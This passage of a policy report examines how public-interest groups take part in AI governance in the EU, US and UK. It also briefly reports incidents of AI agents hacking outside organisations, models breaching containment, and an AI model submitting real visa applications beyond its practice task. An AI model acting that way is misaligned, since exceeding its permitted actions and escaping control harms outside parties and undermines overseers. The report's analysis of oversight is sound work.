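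Having a co-chair from each side makes it harder for either side to speak for the whole Forum. Any further protection for public-interest groups depends on the rules of procedure, which members adopted at the same meeting. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes the rules as a clear framework for making decisions but does not include any voting rules.

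If the 174 appointed members decided by simple majority, adopting an opinion would take 88 votes, so the 36 non-profit organisations would need 52 allies. If the Forum needed consensus, the non-profits could block an opinion, but so could the companies, and any agreed text might be too vague to use. The European Commission rules for the 2018 group told members to seek consensus and provided for a vote if they failed. Under either method, a right to publish a dissenting opinion would help a minority more than a few extra seats would, because officials and journalists could see what the majority had rejected.

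Subgroups may matter more than the full Forum, where a six-hour meeting would give each of 174 members about two minutes to speak. In November, members split into groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Article 67 requires balance in the Forum as a whole but does not repeat the requirement for subgroups. It also provides no money for members' time, so small charities can't send people to as many subgroups as large companies can.

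### Experts who can raise the alarm

The Scientific Panel's members are experts rather than representatives. According to the European Commission, most work at universities, and the rest come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. All 60 have promised to act independently and in the public interest.

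The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars scientific panel members, during their two-year terms, from being employed by an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission must publish the declarations. The ban applies only during the term, so someone could join the day after leaving an AI company. Outsiders would then have to judge from the published declaration and CV whether the old connection mattered.

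The panel's main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" class. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others with comparable capabilities or impact. Developers of these models must assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

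An alert works as follows:

1. Members may start preparing one at any time, without a request from the AI Office.
2. A majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60 members, must approve it, and it must give reasons.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
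4. The AI Office can demand documents from the developer, test the model or require changes. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The Forum has no comparable power. If the AI Office became too friendly with a developer, the panel could use an alert to force it to consider a specific risk and make a decision. But the AI Office does not have to agree, and the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The regulation also does not clearly provide for publishing alerts. It requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but does not mention alerts. An alert that the AI Office closed in private would put little pressure on it.

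The pay rules also favour work that the AI Office requests. The Commission pays experts who lead or contribute to such tasks, but the regulation provides no fee for work they begin on their own initiative. An expert who suspects that officials have missed something may therefore have to investigate without pay.

### Who sees the companies' documents

The panel can request information from a developer only through the Commission. The rapporteur, the member who leads a task, needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task cannot go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide. If it refuses because the request is unnecessary or disproportionate, it must tell the panel why.

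When a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally three people in all, can see the documents. They have access for a limited time and must keep the documents confidential. This protects trade secrets, but an alert needs the approval of 31 members, most of whom would have to rely on what three colleagues could tell them about the evidence.

Even so, the arrangement fills a gap in tripartism because the panel can ask the Commission to obtain facts that the developer has not yet shared outside the company.

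Outside knowledge is especially valuable because the AI Office is short of its own. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The panel's 60 part-time advisers can't replace full-time staff, but they give officials someone to consult besides the companies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. The groups called for the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

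### How independent is the panel?

Panel members have more protection from dismissal than EPA's advisers, whom an administrator can dismiss at will. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert who no longer meets the conditions on independence or confidentiality, and it does not list disagreement with officials as a ground for dismissal. The Commission formally appoints the panel's chair and vice-chair, currently Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Nicolas Moës, on the panel's recommendation.

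The Commission regains control every two years, when it can decline to renew members' terms. It also chooses which experts work on each task, after consulting the chair. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The officials who receive an alert are therefore partly in charge of the panel that issues it. This may cause no trouble while the panel and the AI Office agree, but it would be a problem if the panel wanted to warn about a company that the AI Office had decided to leave alone.

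### The meeting on loss of control

The panel faced its first real test in autumn 2026. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covered models that escaped from tests. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting to discuss such losses of control, how well people can monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

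According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information from the two companies. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk reports that the Commission also wanted information about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a topic on the panel's October agenda.

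This is the best evidence so far that either group has affected the AI Office's work, but it is limited. The Commission is describing cooperation with its own advisers and does not identify which questions came from them. Officials could easily have thought of the main ones themselves, since anyone investigating an escaped model would ask how often it had happened. The evidence would be stronger if the advisers had added a more technical question that the AI Office had at first left out, particularly if the answer led to an enforcement decision.

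### The four questions

| | Advisory Forum | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Can participants see the evidence? | Article 67 gives them no right to companies' documents | A few members can, if a third of the panel supports the request and the AI Office agrees |
| Can they speak before the decision? | When the Commission or the AI Board asks, which the Commission must do on standards requests and common specifications | Yes, including on their own initiative |
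| Do they get a reasoned reply? | The Commission has no duty under Article 67 to give one | The AI Office must give reasons for refusing to seek information, but not for closing an alert |
| Can they challenge the result? | Article 67 gives them no right of appeal | The regulation gives them no right of appeal |

Formally, the Forum is close to the rungs Arnstein called tokenism. Its members can speak, mostly when officials invite them, and officials can ignore what they say. An organisation on the Forum could try to go to court, but membership does not give it standing. It could also complain to the European Ombudsman about poor administration, but the Ombudsman can criticise the Commission without being able to overturn its decisions.

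The panel does better on three of the questions, but it does not represent the public. Its members may spot a dangerous capability sooner than a consumer group would, but they have no mandate to say how much risk people should accept in return for cheaper or better services, or which groups should bear it. Although the Forum's public-interest members have most to contribute on those questions, they have weaker powers than the panel.

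### What practice could still change

Only a change in the law could give the Forum a right to challenge decisions or to see companies' confidential documents. The Commission could make up for several other weaknesses without changing the law. Under Article 67, the Forum gives opinions on request, and nothing in the article prevents the Commission from making a standing request for an opinion on every draft guideline. The Commission could also publish a reply to each opinion explaining which recommendations it rejected and why, and pay the costs of members that cannot otherwise afford to take part.

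The Forum could do some of this itself by adopting rules that require balanced subgroups and let minorities publish dissents. It doesn't need a request to write its annual report, so members could use the report to list each recommendation beside what the Commission did, and to name important decisions on which nobody consulted them. Companies might resist such a report, which is another reason the voting rules matter.

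The Forum and the panel could also make up for each other's weaknesses. If at least three panel members want it, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing with public-interest groups or any other stakeholders, and the Commission must publish the participants and conclusions. A group on the Forum that had collected complaints about AI companions could present them there. The panel could then investigate the models and, if the evidence were strong enough, issue an alert, which the group cannot do itself. The leaders of the panel and the AI Board attended the Forum's November meeting to discuss working together, but they have yet to show that a concern raised by a Forum member can lead to an alert in this way.

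The Forum is too new to judge by its results. It had met only twice by the end of November 2026, and at the second meeting the AI Office was still presenting possible subjects for its advice. A fair test will need an opinion with a specific recommendation, an official draft from before the opinion, and a final text from after it. Even if the text changed as the Forum recommended, officials may have made the change for their own reasons, as Fan and Yao found with EPA's rules.

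## Public-interest groups in writing the EU's AI code of practice and technical standards

Much of the detail behind the AI Act's duties is in a code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, and in technical standards for high-risk systems, which are still unfinished. Public-interest groups took part in writing both. The code went through three drafts before the final text, so anyone can compare what these groups asked for with what they got. That comparison is not yet possible for the Advisory Forum's work.

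### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed it as an adequate way for developers to comply with the Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them.

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, now on the Scientific Panel, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how developers should identify the "systemic" risks of the most powerful models, reduce them by technical means, and manage them within their companies.

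Everyone else could only comment. Nearly 430 submissions had arrived before the chairs released the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) in November 2024. A second draft followed in December and a third in March 2025. According to the European Commission, participants could respond in online meetings or in writing within two weeks.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports more than 1,000 participants. A closing message to participants, republished by the picture agencies' association CEPIC, gives the number as more than 1,400. It also lists 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses, or more than 120 responses for each of the 13 experts.

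### Separate workshops for developers

Model developers also met the chairs in workshops that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report written with the campaign group LobbyControl, describes this difference in access using interviews and confidential lobbying papers. Fifteen of the developers reportedly invited, nearly half, were American companies.

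The other 350 or so organisations joined crowded online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. They could not unmute themselves or type comments during a meeting, and the deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before they had seen the document. Interviewees said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own after the third draft, where they learned that only minor changes were still possible.

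Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders." Other organisations did outnumber developers by roughly ten to one, but participants did not vote on the text. The chairs wrote it, so access to them mattered more than numbers. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that members of civil society led the working groups and that the rules were overly prescriptive.

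There is a reasonable case for giving developers their own meetings. The Act lets the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to help draft the code, while other groups may only support the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because it included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave developers direct access. The chairs also needed to know which tests were feasible, and the British ban on sausage skins shows how badly a regulator can go wrong without industry knowledge.

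This is a good reason to question developers closely, but not to withhold the minutes from other participants. Protecting trade secrets is not a convincing reason either, since the developers were speaking in front of their competitors. Without the minutes, public-interest groups did not know what the developers had argued and could not respond.

The complaints continued until the end of the drafting. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage.

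Campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. One consultancy, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. With so many comments, a summary could affect which arguments the chairs noticed, but the campaigners produced no evidence that the consultants had distorted any comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the consultants.

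### How discrimination left the list of risks

One of the longest disputes was over which risks developers must assess. The first draft listed six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination.

| Version | Treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination |
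|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed systemic risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, beside a new list of optional risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Moved to the optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | Not listed separately, but fundamental rights are among the broad types of risk |

After the second draft, Google and Microsoft sent papers to member states asking for discrimination assessments to become optional. The papers used identical wording, which Corporate Europe Observatory considers proof of coordination, though both companies could have copied the text from a trade association. The third draft made the change, requiring developers to assess discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

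Sixteen organisations and individuals protested in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. The letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025), asked for fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to go on the main list. They warned that the change would also weaken outside evaluation, because evaluators would look only at the risks a developer had selected. Politicians who had negotiated the Act sent a similar letter.

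The signatories answered three arguments for the third draft:

- **The code should build on safety frameworks that companies already use.** The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited set out to address human rights and child abuse material in a meaningful way.
- **Discrimination arises mainly in finished products, such as software that ranks job applicants.** They replied that the way a developer trains and adjusts the underlying model also creates these risks.
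- **The Act covers only risks that result from high-impact capabilities.** They replied that a model can also count as systemic because its impact is equivalent.

The first argument for the change is weak, because a code that copies companies' existing practice will leave out whatever they have chosen to ignore. The second is partly right, because the same model may discriminate in one product and not in another. But a small company that builds on the model usually can't inspect its training data. The legal argument is the most serious. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions both high-impact capabilities and effects on fundamental rights, so each side can find support in it.

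The protest had some effect. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final text includes risks to fundamental rights among its broad types of systemic risk. It also singles out four risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers have more freedom to decide whether their own model poses a systemic risk of discrimination. Automated AI research is no longer listed separately.

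This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because companies made a documented request and a documented change matched it. There is still no evidence that the request caused the change, and the legal argument may have persuaded the chairs on its merits. It is equally unclear who secured the partial reversal. The politicians' letter may have had more influence than the civil society letter, because the politicians had negotiated the Act and could explain what they had meant by it.

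Developers also had leverage that public-interest groups lacked, because a voluntary code is of little use if the main companies refuse to sign it. Meta said it would not sign without significant changes. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government added to the pressure before the code was final. Some public-interest groups, including Reporters Without Borders, walked out. Others stayed because they feared that the code would be even weaker without them, although staying let the Commission present the code as the product of wide consultation.

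### The duty to use outside evaluators

A requirement for independent testing, by contrast, remained in the code from the first draft to the last. The first draft committed developers to "sufficient independent expert testing" before they released a model with systemic risk, and included a question for readers about when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies opposed external evaluation, though much less than they opposed the copyright rules.

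According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final duty requires developers to have qualified, independent outside evaluators assess their models, unless a model is similar to one already proven safe or the developer can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions.

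This gives outsiders a way to check facts that a developer might otherwise keep to itself. But the developer has to find the evaluators, and how hard it looks will affect how often it uses the second exception. Evaluators must also follow strict confidentiality rules, so a consumer group may never see what they found. The chairs had put the duty in their first draft, so public-interest groups at most helped to defend it.

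### How the standards committee works

Technical standards follow a different procedure. The Commission asks the private standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them, which they do through a committee called JTC 21, founded in 2021. Once the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it comply with the matching parts of the Act (a "presumption of conformity"). Most companies will therefore probably use the standards.

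A standard goes through these steps:

1. Experts draft it in a working group and try to reach consensus.
2. National standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN, consult their own committees and decide what position to take.
3. Anyone may comment on the finished draft in a public enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the standard and decides whether to list it.

EU law guarantees a place in this process to organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses, but none of them has a vote. A consumer group can argue for a clause in a working group, and the national bodies can still reject it.

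### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used LinkedIn and other online sources to identify 143 people who appeared to take part in the committee.

| Group | People identified, January 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
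| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the total at more than 200 experts. It may also overstate the share of business members, because consultants and company employees have more reason to advertise such work on LinkedIn, although the report found no reason to expect such a bias.

The Commission has given two accounts of the balance between industry and other participants. In January 2025 it acknowledged that most participants still came from industry. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a survey launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed in between, but the combined figure doesn't show how many experts represented the public. The survey results are on a closed platform, so outsiders can't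 check them.

The balance in the national committees matters more, because they shape the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places in France, the UK and the Netherlands. Civil society held 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

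### What taking part costs

Members of a national body usually pay a fee, and experts typically cover their own travel and hotels. Time is a larger burden. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation said that collecting her side's views while attending meetings was a full-time job. Another non-profit participant waited nine months for access to documents. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which examined the committee, identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation, including the time commitment.

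The EU partly funds these groups' work on standards. According to the European Commission, its average yearly grants are €1.37 million to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation. These grants cover standards on every subject, not only AI. ANEC still has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the trade unions lead a group on making the committee more inclusive.

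Under confidentiality rules, participants also should not share working documents outside the standards system, so a small charity can't send a difficult draft to an outside engineer for help.

### Whose risk counts

Public-interest arguments prevailed in one dispute. Large technology companies wanted JTC 21 to reuse ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert on the committee said the international standard's definition of risk would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

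The Commission concluded that the international standard was unsuitable for the Act's rules on quality management. The committee agreed to review the standard line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. The dispute delayed this work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay.

The wording of the Act supported the critics, and the Commission was willing to enforce it. The critics would find it harder to win on questions the Act leaves open, such as how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system.

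### Secrecy and delay

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It wanted the public to know who employs the experts, which clients the consultants represent, and what happens in meetings. The Commission replied in February 2026 that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are private bodies and that releasing working papers would harm their commercial interests. It also refused to extend the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the standards committee, saying these would exclude AI companies whose technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but they could still be required to disclose those conflicts.

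In April 2026, the European Ombudsman said in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that important questions about transparency remained. In the final decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the content of standards properly. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, but these were suggestions, so membership lists and minutes may stay private.

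The standards are late. The Commission had wanted them in 2025, but it had not listed any for the AI Act by the time of its February 2026 reply. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Commission has said it may issue guidance to fill the gaps. In February it had no plans to write its own common specifications, which would require it to consult the Advisory Forum. The delay gives public-interest groups more time to influence the drafts, but they also have to pay for more meetings.

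## Outside participation in the US and UK AI safety institutes

CEN and CENELEC can limit outside participation partly because they are private bodies. The US and UK AI safety institutes are government bodies, but public-interest groups have an even smaller role in them. Neither institute can order a company to do anything.

### Testing by agreement

A safety institute has to ask a developer for access to a model, whereas a utility commission can demand a company's accounts. If the developer agrees, the institute's staff usually get access shortly before release. They try to make the model do dangerous things, such as plan a cyberattack, and tell the developer what they find. The developer then decides what to fix and when to release the model.

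Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way, but point out that it relies on the companies' goodwill. This gives each company leverage. If testers find just before a launch that a model's safeguards are weak and publish the result, the developer may give them less time with its next model, or none. Even without a threat, testers who want to keep seeing new models have a reason to choose tests the developer will accept, word their findings gently and agree to delays. In terms of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the institute can persuade, but it has no penalties to use when persuasion fails.

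A developer can gain from influencing an institute that makes no rules. Ministers may rely on the institute's findings when deciding whether a new law is needed, and the developer can tell customers that the government has tested its model. If testers play down a risk to protect their access to the developer's models, the developer may escape regulation without lobbying anyone. Outsiders would struggle to find evidence of this because they rarely see the full results or the drafts.

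### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. The institute later published joint reports with its British counterpart on one model from each company.

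Outsiders could join the US institute's consortium, which NIST launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI developers, universities and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Each member signed a research agreement with NIST and offered expertise on subjects such as testing methods. Small organizations could therefore discuss with AI developers how to measure risk. But the consortium did not run the institute, and members had no general right to see test results for another member's model.

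NIST also set the terms of membership. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from a new version of the agreement, and had asked members to help reduce "ideological bias". A group that had joined to work on discrimination could do little except accept the new priorities or leave.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center would still test for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the Commerce Department also made it the industry's main government contact for testing and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Officials who also defend American companies abroad may hesitate to publish a damaging result about one of them. Britain's agriculture ministry had a similar conflict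 before it lost responsibility for food safety.

By October 2026 the NIST center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order for federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

### Two federal advisory bodies

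Two other groups gave outsiders a more formal role in federal AI policy. Congress passed a law at the start of 2021 creating the National AI Advisory Committee to advise the president. The Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport. The table sorts each group's first members by employer.

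| Employer | National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | Homeland-security board, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade associations | 13 | 13 |
| Universities | 7 | 1 |
| Non-profits and unions | 7 | 5 |
| Government | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 22 |

Companies held about half the seats on the committee and nearly 60% on the board, whose members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia. Three of the board's five non-profit members came from civil rights or digital rights groups. As with the EU's Advisory Forum, non-profit status does not reliably show whom a member speaks for. For example, one of the committee's seven non-profit members ran a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

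In November 2024, the homeland-security board produced a voluntary framework on the responsibilities of AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. On the day President Trump took office in January 2025, the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including this board. The chief executives and civil rights groups all lost their seats, but the chief executives had other ways to reach the White House.

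The National AI Advisory Committee has more protection because Congress created it by law, and an administration cannot repeal a law. The law also requires members from universities, companies and civil society. But the commerce secretary appoints them, and the first members' three-year terms ended in 2025. An administration that does not want the committee's advice can leave seats empty, as EPA did with its children's health committee.

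### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four leaders, with Clayton joined by the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. All six are government officials, and nobody named to the task force represents the public.

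Trump said the task force would reach out to consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Consumer groups may get a meeting but have no right to one. The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not help them, because its rules on balance and open meetings do not apply to groups made up entirely of federal officials.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window for its work that ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. AFP's headline, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), gives another part of its purpose. An elected president may prefer light regulation without that being capture, but a group that wants stronger rules is asking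 for something the task force has orders to avoid.

The task force's first case shows how much outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

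The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It put the Pentagon's Emil Michael in charge of a system for reporting them to federal officials but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The next day, the NIST center and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which lists ten practices for handling incidents. The ninth is to notify the government and the tenth is to share information publicly. Both are voluntary, so a company could notify the government of an incident without telling the public.

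Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, is more hopeful. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective if companies work with the government and other major stakeholders. That depends on who counts as a major stakeholder. The companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House before the task force existed, while consumer groups have only been promised that someone will contact them.

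### A research team inside a British ministry

Britain also founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. On the web page for *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the science department. Because it is part of a department, ministers can change its remit or leaders without asking Parliament for a new law.

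A minister told Parliament that AISI's new name reflected what the team had always done. According to the statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), AISI works on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It does not focus on bias and discrimination, which the department said it dealt with elsewhere. Discrimination was one of the main concerns of the civil society groups that protested over the EU's code of practice. A British group with similar concerns would therefore have trouble interesting AISI in discrimination, even if it had a seat there.

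The taskforce that became AISI appointed an advisory board in 2023. Its members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, senior national security officials, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a leader of the medical profession. They were experts, and none came from a consumer or civil liberties group.

Many of AISI's senior staff have worked at AI companies. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, who also came from OpenAI, became vice-chair in September 2026 and advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An institute that hired nobody from industry would struggle to test the most advanced models, and these people accepted lower pay than they could earn at a company. Their backgrounds make a shared outlook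 with industry more likely, though they are not evidence of capture. A House of Lords committee was concerned about this risk and asked AISI's parent department to guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Carpenter and Moss would not count inadvertent influence as capture, but the committee's concern is close to what is called cultural capture.

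The UK government also wants AI companies to do more than provide models for testing. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are public and not legally binding. They cover the use of AI in public services as well as safety research, and the OpenAI agreement also covers investment in British data centres. Ministers who hope for such investment have a reason to want good relations with the companies that might provide it, and AISI works for those ministers.

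AISI publishes some of its findings. In 2024 it said it would keep its detailed methods confidential to prevent developers from manipulating the tests, and would withhold results that were commercially sensitive or affected national security. In May of that year it reported that five models were highly vulnerable to simple attempts to bypass their safeguards, but it identified them only by colours, so readers could not tell which products were affected. AISI has named the models in other published results, including those from its joint tests with the American institute.

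### Seventeen days without access

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers voluntarily agreed to testing before release. But within months, AISI had been unable to get some developers' models, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. A committee of MPs asked the next government to name the companies that had refused.

A more serious failure came in September 2026, under pressure from another government. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. It was reportedly the second time that month Anthropic had not submitted a model. The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according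 to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. This was long enough for AISI to miss the period before a launch, when a developer can most easily fix a problem. Politico's account relied on unnamed sources, so without a leak the British public might not have known that its testers had lost access.

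The episode does not fit the usual theory of capture, in which companies get a regulator to do what they want, because the companies had little obvious reason to want it. But it shows that AISI's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, had reported in July that the administration was already choosing which companies could use new models.

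### What outsiders can do

| | NIST center (US) | Super Intelligence Force (US) | AISI (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can participants see the evidence? | Mostly only what the center publishes | No right to see it, and companies report incidents to officials | Mostly only what AISI publishes |
| Can they speak before the decision? | Through the consortium or when the center asks for comments | If the task force contacts them | If AISI invites them |
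| Do they get a reasoned reply? | No general duty to give one | No general duty to give one | No general duty to give one |
| Can they challenge the result? | Rarely, since voluntary guidance leaves little to take to court | Rarely, for the same reason | Rarely, since AISI makes no binding decisions |

Freedom of information laws apply to NIST and to AISI's department, but both countries' laws have exemptions for trade secrets and national security. British groups can also send evidence to a committee of MPs, and by convention the government replies to the committee's report. This indirect route gets them closer to a reasoned answer than anything inside AISI does, although the government responds to the MPs' recommendations rather than to each group's evidence.

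### Independent laboratory or regulator

Some proposals would make AISI independent of ministers without giving it powers over companies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written after discussions with industry, academics and civil society, recommended that Parliament set up AISI as a separate technical body to develop tests, support outside assessors, and share information with regulators and the public. The paper argued that companies cooperate with AISI because they trust its expertise, and would trust it less if it could punish them. It also warned against defining AISI's role only in terms of national security, five months before the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

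Airlines reported their own safety problems to the Federal Aviation Administration once it promised to be lenient, which gives some support to the point about trust. Legal independence could also protect AISI from ministers who want a company's investment. According to the paper, the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became less effective because the government never made it independent as planned.

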